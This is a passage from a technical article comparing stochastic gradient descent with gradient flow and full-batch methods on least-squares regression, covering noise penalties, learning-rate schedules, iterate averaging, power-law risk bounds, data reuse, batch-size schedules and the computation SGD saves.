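| 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 1.083 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| 1.5 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.750 |
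| 1.9 | 5.000 | 4.750 | 5.750 |

At γ = 0.1 the noise adds about 1% to the risk, which would be hard to see in an experiment, but reaching the same matched time takes ten times as many steps as at γ = 1. Near the stability limit, feedback accounts for most of the penalty, so going from γ = 1 to γ = 1.9 multiplies the penalty by 19 while less than doubling the learning rate.

A ridge penalty helps in the same problem, and SGD noise does not replace it. Suppose the true parameters are also Gaussian, each with variance 1, which makes δ = 1 the best ridge penalty. Gradient flow on the ridge objective then ends at a risk of 0.71, which is 0.29 lower than without ridge. At γ = 1 the noise adds 0.16 to this risk, compared with 0.25 without ridge, so explicit regularisation also makes the noise less harmful.

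The formula can also be checked on the earlier problem with two training examples, where n = 2, G = 2, H = 1, γ = 0.5 and the lowest value of ℒ is 1. These values give m = 0.25, Ψ∞ = 4/3 and a noise penalty of 1/6, which matches the value of 0.167 found directly from SGD's variance. A problem with one parameter is far outside the theorem's scope, but the averaging in the key lemma is exact here because both examples have the same input. The predicted path to the limit is less accurate. After one step the mean of SGD is 0.5, while gradient flow at the matched time is at 0.39, because a single step covers half the distance to the minimum.

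### Checks on image data

The theorem does not give values for its constants, so it cannot guarantee accuracy at any particular size. Real images are also not independent Gaussian vectors. Paquette and colleagues therefore compared the equations with SGD on random-features models. These models multiply each input by a fixed random matrix, apply a non-linear function to each entry and train only a linear model on the result. Each is a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer, so training it with squared loss is still least squares.

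Paquette and colleagues used 4,000 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 2,000 random features and a ridge penalty of 0.01. They ran SGD once for each of several learning rates. The solution of the Volterra equation matched the training loss of these single runs, and Ω matched the risk on the test images.

The larger check used the one million images of cars and planes in CIFAR-5M, a collection of five million small colour images. Paquette and colleagues trained on 6,000 random features with γ = 0.8 and between 4,000 and 40,000 examples, so some models had more parameters than examples and others had fewer. Single runs again followed the predicted curves for both risks. Paquette and colleagues computed the predictions from the singular values and vectors of the training features and from the covariance of the features over all one million images, without fitting any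 constants to the runs.

Such agreement is evidence about the noise term only if that term is large enough to see. It should be large enough in the training loss, because with the features scaled as in the theorem, γ = 0.8 gives m of about 0.4, so SGD should end with roughly 1.7 times the training loss of gradient flow. The plots are a less sharp test of the penalty itself, because they show the total population risk, which includes the risk of gradient flow.

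Image data also fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. After scaling to a trace of n, the largest eigenvalue of G for the raw car and plane images is about 259,000 out of a total of 1,000,000, or 26%. For 2,000 Gaussian examples with 1,930 features, it is 4 out of 2,000, or 0.2%. Random features flatten the spectrum only a little, reducing the largest eigenvalue's share from 9.3% to 7.1% on the 60,000 MNIST images. A step along such a direction is not tiny, so the theorem does not guarantee the good match seen on images.

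In simulations of linear regression on Gaussian data with 100 to 6,400 examples, ten runs clustered more tightly around the predicted curve as the problem grew, but the population risk varied more between runs than the training loss did. For Gaussian random features at γ = 1.5, Paquette and colleagues found close agreement with the prediction at large n, while at moderate n the largest deviations appeared in the middle of training.

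## When the excess risk disappears

In the long run, the noise penalty for least squares is proportional to the learning rate times the final training loss. It therefore vanishes if the learning rate decays to zero slowly enough or if the model can fit the training data exactly. A small constant learning rate keeps the penalty small, and averaging the parameters over many steps removes it even if the learning rate stays constant.

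### Learning rates that decay to zero

Paquette and colleagues proved that the noise penalty tends to zero if the learning rate γ(t) tends to zero while the matched time Γ(t) grows without limit. The effect of old noise fades as Γ grows, and new noise becomes too weak to replace it as γ falls. If the learning rates had a finite sum, training would stop short of gradient flow's limit, and some of the early noise would remain.

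The problem with two training examples, where x = 1 and the targets are 0 and 2, shows this with the schedule γₖ = 1/k. If yₖ is the target that SGD draws at step k, then

wₖ = wₖ₋₁ − (1/k)(wₖ₋₁ − yₖ) = ((k − 1)wₖ₋₁ + yₖ)/k

This is the formula for a running average, so wₖ is the mean of the first k targets drawn. The targets have variance 1, so wₖ has variance 1/k and the noise penalty is 1/(2k). After 100 steps the penalty is 0.005, whereas at a constant rate of 0.5 it settles at 0.167. As the penalty shrinks, the excess risk of SGD approaches 0.125, the value for gradient descent at the training minimum, and goes no lower. If SGD reshuffles the data instead, the penalty is zero at the end of every epoch, because wₖ then equals the mean training target.

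This schedule is slow. After k steps, the rates 1/k add up to only about ln k + 0.58, so a million steps cover about 13% of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature 0.01. Paquette and colleagues consider 1/k too slow for high-dimensional problems and "effectively non-stochastic". They suggest γₖ = n/(n + k), which is 1/(1 + t) after t epochs and gives Γ(t) = ln(1 + t). If the training loss settles at a positive value, their formula implies that the penalty from a direction with eigenvalue g above ½ then falls as 1/t. For g below ½ it falls as t^(−2g), as does gradient flow's squared error in that direction.

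### A small constant learning rate

At a constant learning rate, the penalty is roughly proportional to γ when γ is small. Veiga, Remizova and Macris (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk and its Exact Solution*, derived this for stochastic gradient flow by writing its path as

w(t) = v(t) + √γ z(t)

where v is gradient flow and z is a Gaussian fluctuation with mean zero. For least squares with uncorrelated features of variance 1, the test risk is then

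R(SGF at t) = R(v(t)) + (γ/2) E[tr Cov(z(t))]

Veiga and colleagues compute the covariance of z by adding up the gradient noise from each point on the gradient-flow path, damped by the curvature along the rest of the path. Because they measure the noise on the noiseless path, the formula omits the feedback between the noise and the training loss. In the earlier Gaussian example with half as many parameters as training examples, the small-rate formula gives a final penalty of 0.125γ, which is 5% too low at γ = 0.1 and half the exact value at γ = 1. The derivation is not rigorous. It uses a path integral, a method from physics that sums over all possible trajectories. Veiga and colleagues expect the result to agree with the Volterra equations at small learning rates.

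They applied the formula to a model with weak features. The target depends on d Gaussian features plus label noise of variance μ², and the true parameter vector has length 1. The model trains on a random subset of p features, so the missing ones act as further label noise. For large n, d and p, and after long training, their result amounts to

noise penalty → (γp/4) · (1 − p/d + μ²) · (1 − p/n) for p < n, and 0 for p ≥ n

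The second factor is the part of the targets' variance that the chosen features cannot explain. The third is the share of that variance left in the training residuals after the fit. Here the inputs have a mean squared length of p, so the penalty depends on γp. If γ shrinks faster than 1/d as the problem grows, the penalty vanishes even for p < n.

This model shows double descent, in which the test risk rises to a peak as the number of parameters p approaches the number of examples n, then falls again. The peak comes from gradient flow alone, because at p = n the final risk of gradient flow diverges while the noise penalty is zero. Below the peak, the penalty is (γp/2)(1 − p/n)² times the gradient-flow risk. In the simulations by Veiga and colleagues, with n = 400 and γ = 0.001, the penalty is at most about 3% of that risk.

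The simulated differences between SGD and gradient descent, averaged over 1,000 random subsets of 1,000 features, agreed well with the long-run formula. But the formula underestimated the difference at matched times between about 1 and 10, likely because it omits the feedback, which should add at least a quarter to the noise with 400 or more parameters. The largest differences occurred in models with p > n early in training and in models with p < n later.

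Larger batches have the same effect as a smaller learning rate. Nishiyama and Imaizumi re-derived the Volterra equations from a different starting point and found a penalty of γ/B times an integral over the past training loss. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* shows that SGD also reduces to gradient flow as γ goes to zero on non-linear models whose output depends on a few projections of the input.

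At a small learning rate, the difference in risk between SGD and gradient flow comes from SGD's finite steps as well as its noise, and the two effects are of the same order. Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated both for linear regression on fresh data. With one Gaussian feature of variance 1, label noise of variance 1, a start at distance 1 from the true parameter, and matched time 0.5, their formula gives SGD a lower expected risk than gradient flow for every batch size B of 4 or more. The noise terms raise the risk by an amount that shrinks as 1/B, while the finite-step term lowers it by an amount that does not depend on B. SGD has the lower risk in these cases because its discrete steps have moved further towards the minimum, as steps of gradient descent would have done.

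*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) notes that neural networks typically train with a learning rate close to 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, far above the small rates at which gradient flow is accurate.

### Models that can fit the training data exactly

In the interpolation regime, SGD noise shrinks to zero along with the residuals, so the learning rate can stay constant if it is below the stability limit. Paquette and colleagues conclude that there is "no excess risk due to SGD" in this regime. Zou and colleagues found that SGD's risk is always higher than gradient descent's in the same regime. Both statements are correct, because the first is about the limit of long training and the second is about any finite number of steps.

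Suppose a one-parameter model has two training examples with targets of 0 and inputs whose squares are 0.5 and 1.5, so w = 0 fits both. Starting from w = 1 with step size γ = 0.5 and batch size B = 1 for SGD, gradient descent halves w at each step, while SGD multiplies it by 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. If new examples also have targets of 0 and a mean squared input of 1, the excess risk is w²/2.

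| Steps | Excess risk of GD | Expected excess risk of SGD | Noise penalty | SGD risk ÷ GD risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.031 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.00049 | 0.00149 | 0.00100 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000044 | 0.0000040 | 9.31 |

The penalty is positive at every step but tends to zero, even though the ratio of SGD's expected risk to gradient descent's grows without limit. SGD takes about 19% more steps than gradient descent to reach any given expected risk.

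The limit is less relevant if the labels are noisy and stopping early is best. Gradient flow then has its lowest risk before it has fitted the label noise, while the training loss and the noise penalty are both still positive. An early-stopped model can therefore have a noise penalty even if it has enough parameters to fit all the data, and reducing that penalty requires a smaller learning rate, a larger batch or averaging.

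### Constant noise and noise that depends on the residuals

Many analyses assume a constant noise covariance, because the differential equation for SGD then has a known solution. Such a model misses this convergence, as in the one-parameter example of Ali and colleagues. In that example, all targets are zero. Let G be the mean squared input. The equations with the true noise and with constant noise are

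dw = −Gw dt + θw dW (noise proportional to w)

dw = −Gw dt + θ dW (constant noise)

with θ² = γG/B. In the first, the mean square of w changes in proportion to e^(−(2G − θ²)t), so w converges to zero if θ² < 2G. In the second, the mean of w also goes to zero, but its variance tends to γ/(2B). With γ = 0.5 and B = 1, as in the table above, the constant-noise version predicts a lasting excess risk of 0.125, where the true value is zero.

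Constant noise is not always a worse approximation than state-dependent noise, which changes with the parameters. Ankirchner and Perko compared how well gradient flow, constant noise and state-dependent noise approximate the expected risk of SGD on linear regression with label noise. Their constant noise has the covariance found at the point where gradient flow ends. The ranking of the three depends on the batch size and on the kurtosis of the features, which measures how heavy their tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian.

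With one feature, the versions with constant and state-dependent noise are equally accurate at batch size B = (kurtosis − 1)/2. State-dependent noise is more accurate for smaller batches, and constant noise for somewhat larger ones. For Gaussian features the crossover is at B = 1, so constant noise is more accurate at moderate batch sizes above 1. This happens because two errors offset each other. Leaving out the extra noise of the early steps makes the predicted risk too low, and ignoring the finite size of the steps makes it too high. Gradient flow is the most accurate for large enough batches, but the required size grows without limit the longer SGD fluctuates around the minimum. Simulations with at least 100 million runs per setting confirmed these rankings. The analysis covers SGD on fresh samples, and Ankirchner and Perko say that it does not easily extend to reused training data.

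These results do not contradict the example of Ali and colleagues. Their constant version assumes that the residuals have a fixed size, although they vanish at the solution. In such a problem, Ankirchner and Perko's constant would be zero and their approximation would reduce to gradient flow. The long-run penalty depends on the size of the noise at the end of training.

### Averaging the iterates

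Averaging SGD's parameters over many steps cancels most of its lasting fluctuations around the training minimum, even at a constant learning rate. In the problem with targets 0 and 2, an SGD step gives wₖ₊₁ − wₖ = −γ(wₖ − yₖ), where yₖ is now the target used in that step. Adding this up over K steps and rearranging gives

average of w₀ … w_(K−1) = average of the drawn targets − (w_K − w₀)/(γK)

The first term is the running average that the 1/k schedule produces, with variance 1/K. At γ = 0.5 the second term is at most 4/K, because w stays between 0 and 2. Averaging the iterates therefore gives the benefit of a decaying learning rate while the steps stay large. More generally, for a direction with curvature s and gradient noise of constant variance σ², the variance of the average is close to σ²/(s²K) after many steps. This approximation does not depend on the learning rate, because a larger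 rate widens the fluctuations but also makes them reverse sooner, and the two effects cancel.

Even with averaging, SGD's noise does not lower the expected risk below that of gradient descent with the same averaging. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the mean of the averaged SGD parameters is the average of the gradient descent path. The average also includes the early steps, when the parameters were far from the minimum. The error from these steps shrinks only as 1/K, so it is often better to start averaging later. Ali and colleagues list papers from 2013 onwards that obtained optimal error rates for least squares by averaging SGD at a constant learning rate.

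### A bound against ridge regression

The title of the paper by Ali and colleagues refers to the implicit regularisation of stochastic gradient flow, which could suggest that the noise regularises. Their main theorem compares stochastic gradient flow at time t with ridge regression at penalty 1/t, for any data matrix and a small enough learning rate. As before, risk is the expected squared distance from the true parameters. If the training loss of stochastic gradient flow is at most Ae^(−ut) + v, the theorem bounds its risk minus the risk of ridge by the sum of three terms, averaged over the label noise:

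1. 0.69 × the variance of ridge
2. (γn/B) Σᵢ A sᵢ/(sᵢ − u/2) · (e^(−ut) − e^(−2tsᵢ))
3. (γn/B) Σᵢ v (1 − e^(−2tsᵢ))

The sᵢ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. The first term is also present for gradient flow, and follows from the earlier result that gradient flow's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. The other two come from the noise and are non-negative. The second, which Ali and colleagues call the "price of stochasticity", starts at zero, rises while the residuals are large and then vanishes. The third grows towards a constant that reflects the lasting fluctuations around the least-squares solution. It is zero in the interpolation regime, where v = 0. The regularisation in this theorem therefore comes from gradient flow, and the noise only makes the bound looser.

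The bound holds for every data matrix because its proof allows for the case where all the training error comes from a single example. This makes the noise terms about n times larger than if the error were spread evenly across examples, as in homogenized SGD.

Ali and colleagues evaluated the bound on a problem with 100 examples, 500 correlated features, batches of 20 and a learning rate of about 0.0002. With both methods tuned to balance bias and variance, the bound put the risk of stochastic gradient flow at 1.0032 times that of ridge. Over the whole path, the largest ratio was 2.56 for the bound and 1.72 for SGD itself. The small difference at the best stopping time is weak evidence about noise in general, because the model could fit the data, the learning rate was tiny, and gradient flow alone is already close to ridge. The differences were larger with larger steps and smaller batches.

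### Zero penalty with a ridge term, and without one

Adding a ridge penalty to a model that could fit the data exactly brings back the noise penalty. The ridge term pulls the parameters away from a perfect fit, so the training loss stays above zero and the noise persists at any constant learning rate. The total risk can still be much lower than without the ridge term. The table applies the formulas of Paquette and colleagues to the earlier Gaussian example, now with twice as many parameters as training examples. The label noise and each true parameter have variance 1, and γ = 1.

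| | Final training loss per example, SGD | Risk of gradient flow | Noise penalty | Risk of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ridge penalty | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Best ridge penalty (δ = 1) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

A model that predicted zero for every input would have a risk of 1.00. Without ridge, SGD matches gradient flow exactly in the limit, but both have a higher risk than this because they have fitted the noise in the labels.

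## Finite-sample bounds, and the computation SGD saves

The Volterra equations give the noise penalty exactly, but only in the limit of high dimension. For a finite training set, Zou and colleagues bounded the penalty using the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. Later bounds for power-law eigenvalues show that noise often raises the risk by no more than a constant factor if the learning rate decays. On many data sets, SGD needs far fewer gradient evaluations than full-batch training, so it can reach a lower risk with the same amount of computation even though its noise only adds risk.

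### A bound from the eigenvalues of the data

Let h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the population covariance H, and let w† be the minimum-norm solution. SGD takes k steps at a constant learning rate γ, so the matched time is t = γk. Zou and colleagues assume that a perfect fit exists, that γ is at most a small constant divided by tr(H), and that the features, once decorrelated and rescaled, are independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. With high probability over the training inputs, the fluctuation error is then at most a constant times

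{ log k · [ tr(H) log n / k + j log^(5/2) n / (√n k) ] + (γ log^(5/2) n / √n) Σ_{i>j} hᵢ } × min{ ‖w†‖², t · w†ᵀSw† }

where S = XᵀX/n, as before. The index j is free, so one can pick whichever value makes the bound smallest.

The proof bounds the harm from one step's noise by a product. One factor is the training loss at that step. The other is the largest value, over the training examples, of

xᵢᵀ (I − γS)^m H (I − γS)^m xᵢ

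where m is the number of steps still to come. This is the effect on the population risk of noise along xᵢ after m steps have damped it. Training damps noise according to S, but the risk depends on H, so the proof splits H into S and the difference H − S, which shrinks as the sample grows.

| Part of the bound | Source |
|---|---|
| log k · tr(H) log n / k | Noise measured with S in place of H, which later steps damp effectively |
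| log k · j log^(5/2) n / (√n k) | The difference between H and S in the j strongest directions |
| (γ log^(5/2) n / √n) Σ_{i>j} hᵢ | The same difference in all weaker directions, which shrinks with γ but not with k |
| min{‖w†‖², t · w†ᵀSw†} | The size of the fit |

Because w† fits every training example, w†ᵀSw† is the mean squared target. Early in training, the second entry in the minimum is smaller, and the bound grows with t. Later, the entry containing the norm of w† is smaller, and the bound stops growing.

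The bound describes how the penalty scales but is too loose to estimate the penalty on a particular data set. With natural logarithms, log^(5/2) n / √n falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 330,000 examples. Zou and colleagues leave open a matching lower bound and an analysis of sampling without replacement.

### Gradient descent's own risk, and training without end

The total risk of SGD also includes the risk of gradient descent. To bound it, Zou and colleagues assume that each true parameter is Gaussian with variance ω² and that the label noise has variance σ². They compare GD with ridge regression, whose risk other researchers had already bounded. Define

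μ = 1/t + (1/n) Σ_{i>j*} hᵢ

where j* is the smallest j for which h_{j+1} ≤ 1/t + (1/n) Σ_{i>j} hᵢ. The quantity μ acts as a ridge penalty, and j* counts the directions strong enough to stand out from it. For a learning rate below 1/h₁, GD's excess risk is at most a constant times the sum of four terms:

| Term | Source of error |
|---|---|
| ω²μ² Σ_{i≤j*} 1/hᵢ | Shrinkage of the true signal in strong directions |
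| ω² Σ_{i>j*} hᵢ | Signal in weak directions, which GD largely fails to learn |
| σ² j*/n | Label noise fitted in strong directions |
| σ² Σ_{i>j*} hᵢ² / (nμ²) | Label noise fitted in weak directions |

Longer training lowers μ, which reduces the error from shrinkage and increases the error from fitting label noise. As t grows without limit, 1/t vanishes, but in a model with many weak directions μ tends to (1/n) Σ_{i>j*} hᵢ rather than to zero. The weak directions together then act as a permanent ridge penalty, so a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

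For example, suppose n = 1,000, ω² = σ² = 1, one direction has variance 1 and a million others have variance 10⁻⁸ each. After unlimited training, μ = 10⁻⁵. The missed signal contributes 0.01 to the bound and the two label-noise terms contribute 0.001 each, totalling about 0.012 before the constant. Predicting zero for every input would give an excess risk of about 0.5.

The bound on the fluctuation error also stays useful in this limit. At a fixed j, its first two parts vanish as k grows, and raising j then makes the remaining part arbitrarily small. In this limit, SGD at a constant learning rate therefore has the same risk as the minimum-norm solution, which is small under benign overfitting. Zou and colleagues contrast this with earlier risk bounds for multi-pass SGD, which grew without limit as k increased. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model changes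 when one training example changes, also grow with the sum of the learning rates and do not distinguish SGD from GD.

### How much the noise costs on power-law data

Many theorists model real data with a power law, hᵢ = i^(−a), under which each direction varies a little less than the one before. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, also assume that direction i contributes i^(−b) to the variance of the targets, so a larger b means an easier problem. Their model trains M parameters on a random projection of Gaussian features. It uses batches of one, sampled with replacement, and halves the learning rate at regular intervals. Ignoring logarithms, and for t^(1/a) below M, the excess risk has the order

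M^(1−b) + t^((1−b)/a) + t^(1/a)/n + noise penalty

These terms are the information lost in the projection, the signal GD has not yet learned, the label noise GD has fitted, and the fluctuation around GD. The noise penalty is at most of order

γ [ t^(1/a−1) + t^(1/a)/n ]

and for t up to about n it is at least of order γ t^(1/a−1). These two bounds match up to a factor of log n, which fills part of the gap that Zou and colleagues left.

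If a ≥ b > 1 and the initial learning rate is at most of order 1/log n, the penalty is at most of the same order as the other terms up to t ≈ n^(a/b). GD also stops improving at this time, so SGD reaches the same rate as GD stopped at the optimal time.

Reusing data therefore helps in this model by allowing longer training. One pass gives t ≈ n and an error of order n^((1−b)/a), while about n^(a/b−1) passes lower it to n^((1−b)/b). With a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, one pass gives about 0.032 and 100 passes give 0.010, ignoring constants and assuming that the model is large enough. In simulations with these exponents, Lin and colleagues fitted slopes close to the predicted −0.25 and −0.33, even though they reused the examples in sequence instead of sampling them with replacement. In a related result, Wu and colleagues found that under any power-law spectrum, the risk of GD is at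 most a constant factor above that of one-pass SGD, whatever the true parameters are.

Noise matters more on easier problems, where a < b < a + 1. The signal then lies mostly in the strong directions, so GD learns it quickly, and the fluctuation becomes the larger error unless the learning rate shrinks as the data set grows. For a = 2 and b = 2.5, the best initial learning rate at k ≈ n falls as n^(−0.2). Multi-pass SGD then only matches the convergence rate of one-pass SGD.

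### How often a data set can be repeated

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of repeating data by an effective reuse rate E, defined so that K epochs on n examples give the same risk as one pass over E·n fresh examples. Each run uses its best constant learning rate, and SGD reshuffles the data every epoch.

In their first model, the smallest eigenvalue h_min is above zero and the dimension d is fixed. Let e₀ be the initial error in the slowest directions. Near the best learning rate, the excess risk is approximately

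½ h_min e₀² exp(−2 h_min γKn) + γσ² tr(H)/4 + σ²d/(2n)

The middle term is the noise penalty, and the last term is the risk of the exact least-squares solution. With few epochs, SGD needs a fairly large γ to make the exponential small, so the noise penalty dominates and the risk is

(σ² tr(H)/(8h_min)) · log(Kn)/(Kn)

Each extra epoch lets γ shrink further, so it is worth about as much as an epoch of fresh data. Once K is much larger than log n, the noise is negligible and only σ²d/(2n) remains, which repetition cannot reduce. The reuse rate is therefore close to K at first and levels off at

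E ≈ (tr(H)/(4 h_min d)) log n

If all eigenvalues are equal, the ceiling is a quarter of log n, or about 3.5 for a million examples.

In this model, repeating the data helps SGD by removing the noise that SGD itself introduces. A decaying learning rate removes much of this noise in a single pass, and Yan and colleagues note that the reuse rate is then at most of the order of h₁/h_min, however large n is. The growth with log n therefore depends on keeping the learning rate constant.

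Their second model has no label noise. Each example contains one feature, and feature frequencies follow a power law. The ceiling on E grows as a power of n, because repeating examples gives no information about features missing from the data set, and larger data sets contain more of the rare features. In a simulation with a predicted exponent of 2/7 ≈ 0.286, the fitted exponent was 0.279.

Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on data sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, at a constant learning rate, and compared these runs with one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens. Repeated data was nearly as good as fresh data for roughly the first five epochs. The epoch at which the reuse rate fell to 0.75K was approximately 0.80 log n + 5.21, with n in billions of tokens, so a tenfold larger data set allows at most about two more epochs. The fit uses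 five data sets spanning only a factor of ten, too narrow a range to distinguish a logarithm from a small power of n. The experiment does not separate the effect of SGD noise from that of limited data.

### Batch size and the noise that survives

Batch size enters the power-law theory in a simple way. Chen and colleagues study the same kind of projected model with a schedule that raises the learning rate, holds it constant and then lowers it. At step s, SGD draws a batch of Bₛ examples without replacement, and this batch contributes to the final fluctuation in proportion to

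(n − Bₛ) / (Bₛ(n − 1))

This is the factor 1/Bₛ for sampling with replacement, multiplied by the earlier correction for sampling without replacement. With n = 512, the product is 0.123 for batches of 8 and 0.002 for batches of half the data set.

The noise from some steps matters more than that from others, because later steps damp it. Chen and colleagues weight each step s by its influence on the final risk:

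φₛ = γₛ² Σⱼ hⱼ² Π_{r>s} (1 − γᵣhⱼ)²

Here the hⱼ are the eigenvalues of the projected features' covariance. The factor γₛ² reflects the size of the noise that step s adds, and the product gives the fraction of that noise left after the remaining steps. The fluctuation in the final risk is proportional to the φ-weighted average of the batch factors, up to a logarithmic factor.

For a fixed number of steps and total gradient evaluations, Σ φₛ/Bₛ is smallest when the batch size Bₛ is proportional to √φₛ. φₛ rises while the learning rate is constant, because later noise has less time to fade, and falls as the learning rate decays. The best schedule therefore uses its largest batches near the end of the constant phase.

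Chen and colleagues tested this with 512 examples, 512 steps and an average batch size of 8. The best schedule had a peak batch size of 23 and reduced the fluctuation to 0.656 times its value under constant batches, compared with a predicted 0.599. A schedule that started with small batches and ended with large ones raised the fluctuation to 1.181 times the constant-batch value. The calculation requires the true covariance, so practitioners cannot use it directly, and the theorem covers only training times up to about n/log n.

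### Why an epoch of SGD goes further

SGD makes more progress per gradient evaluation than GD on data with a few dominant directions. For the summed training loss, let g_max be the largest eigenvalue of G = XᵀX. GD becomes unstable if its learning rate exceeds 2/g_max, and each step takes a whole epoch. Without a ridge penalty, SGD on single examples becomes unstable only above 2n/tr(G), and it takes n steps per epoch. If tr(G) = n and g_max = 100, an epoch of SGD at learning rate γ = 1 advances the matched time by 1, while an epoch of GD advances it by at most 0.02.

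Paquette and colleagues express this difference through two condition numbers, where δ is the ridge penalty:

κ = (g_max + δ)/(g_min + δ), κ̄ = (tr(G)/n)/(g_min + δ)

The ordinary condition number κ depends on the largest eigenvalue, while the averaged condition number κ̄ depends on the trace. The number of epochs plain GD needs is proportional to κ. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, makes it proportional to √κ, the best possible scaling for methods that use only gradients. With the best settings, each epoch of full-batch momentum multiplies the distance to the solution by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) in the long run.

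SGD with γ = n/tr(G) needs a number of epochs proportional to κ̄. Without ridge, and with tr(G) = n, Paquette and colleagues proved that the gap between SGD's training loss and its limit shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2κ̄)) per epoch in the long run. It cannot shrink faster than gradient flow's, whose factor is e^(2/κ̄) at the same learning rate. They define the implicit-conditioning ratio (ICR) as

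ICR = κ̄/√κ

A value below 1 favours SGD, and a value above 1 favours full-batch momentum. The ratio omits constants, so it predicts the number of epochs only roughly.

Two spectra show the difference. The first has n = 1,000, one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.9. The second comes from independent Gaussian features with d/n = 0.81 and inputs of mean squared length 1. Random matrix theory gives its extreme eigenvalues as (1 ± 0.9)²/0.81. The table gives the number of epochs, calculated from the long-run rates, needed to bring the training loss 1,000 times closer to its limit.

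| | One dominant direction | Gaussian data, d/n = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 4.46 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.9 | 0.0123 |
| κ | 111 | 361 |
| κ̄ | 1.11 | 81 |
| ICR | 0.105 | 4.26 |
| Epochs of SGD, γ = 1 | 7 | 280 |
| Epochs of full-batch momentum | 18 | 33 |
| Epochs of plain GD | 190 | 620 |

In the first case, the dominant direction forces full-batch methods to take small steps but barely affects SGD. In the second case, no direction dominates, and many directions vary weakly. Momentum then helps far more than extra steps do, although SGD still beats plain GD. The noise slows SGD down. On the first spectrum, SGD's training loss shrinks by a factor of e^0.95 per epoch, compared with e^1.8 for gradient flow at matched time.

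### The ratio on image data

The eigenvalues that Paquette and colleagues report for standardised image data, scaled so that tr(G) = n, give the following values without a ridge penalty:

| Data | Examples | Features | κ̄ | √κ | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 91 | 711 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 2,130 | 4,860 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-5M | 5,000,000 | 3,072 | 9.7 | 3,410 | 0.003 |
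| Gaussian | 2,000 | 1,930 | 2,940 | 109 | 27 |
| Gaussian | 2,000 | 100 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

SGD does better than momentum on all three image data sets. On Gaussian data, momentum does better when there are nearly as many features as examples, because the smallest eigenvalue is then close to zero. With 20 examples per feature, SGD does better on Gaussian data too, and can solve the problem in a fraction of an epoch.

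These ratios describe the last stage of convergence, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue. On the raw CIFAR-10 images, either method would need thousands of epochs to reach that stage, and practical training stops long before then. Image data also fit the equivalence theorem's assumptions poorly, so the direction of the advantage is more reliable than its size.

*Trajectory of Mini-Batch Momentum* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) analyses SGD with momentum on least squares, using batches that are a fixed fraction of the training set. Below a batch fraction of roughly the ICR, momentum gives no real improvement over plain SGD. Above this saturation point, SGD with momentum converges as fast per step as full-batch momentum. On the spectrum with one dominant direction, a batch of about 100 of the 1,000 examples would therefore be enough to match full-batch momentum. For Gaussian data, the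 paper gives the rate below saturation as ζ/((1 − ζ)κ̄), where ζ is the batch fraction. Setting this equal to 1/√κ puts the saturation point at about 81% of the data for d/n = 0.81, so mini-batches save little computation in that case.

### Gradients needed to reach a given risk

Fast convergence on the training loss does not guarantee a low population risk, so Zou and colleagues also counted the steps needed to reach a target risk. With eigenvalues hᵢ = i^(−1−r) and constant ω² and σ², GD reaches its best rate, n^(−r/(r+1)), at t ≈ n. Because GD can use a constant learning rate, this takes about n steps, or n² single-example gradients.

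SGD must also reach t ≈ n, but with a learning rate small enough to keep the fluctuation below this risk. Ignoring logarithms, their bounds allow a learning rate of n^(−r/(r+1)) for r > 1 and n^(−1/2) for r ≤ 1. SGD therefore needs more steps but fewer gradients:

| | GD | SGD, r ≤ 1 | SGD, r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | n | n^1.5 | n^((2r+1)/(r+1)) |
| Single-example gradients | n² | n^1.5 | n^((2r+1)/(r+1)) |
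| For n = 10,000: gradients | 100 million | 1 million | 10 million (r = 3) |

For r ≤ 1, the full gradient count for SGD includes a factor of log^3.5 n, so SGD is guaranteed to use fewer gradients than GD only above about two billion examples. In Zou and colleagues' small simulated problems, however, with the learning rate tuned for each method, SGD took more steps than GD to reach a given risk but used fewer gradients.

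The learning rate in this calculation is small partly because it is held constant and the final parameters are used. Lin and colleagues use a decaying schedule, which removes most of the noise and permits an initial rate of order 1/log n. On a comparable problem with a = b, SGD then needs about n gradients, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n² for GD. They obtain the same rates by averaging the parameters at a constant learning rate.

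### What a fixed budget compares

The spectrum with one dominant direction shows how an experiment that gives each method the same number of gradient computations can mislead. Suppose the targets contain no noise, new inputs have the same second moments as the training inputs, and the initial error is equally large in every direction. The population risk is then proportional to the training loss. Each method may compute up to 5,000 single-example gradients (five epochs), and gradient flow runs to SGD's matched time for comparison. The value for SGD comes from the Volterra equation, and the others come from exact formulas.

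| Method | Matched time reached | Share of the initial risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 5 | 0.01% |
| SGD, γ = 1 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Full-batch GD, best learning rate | 0.1 | 84% |
| Full-batch momentum, best settings | n/a | 56% |

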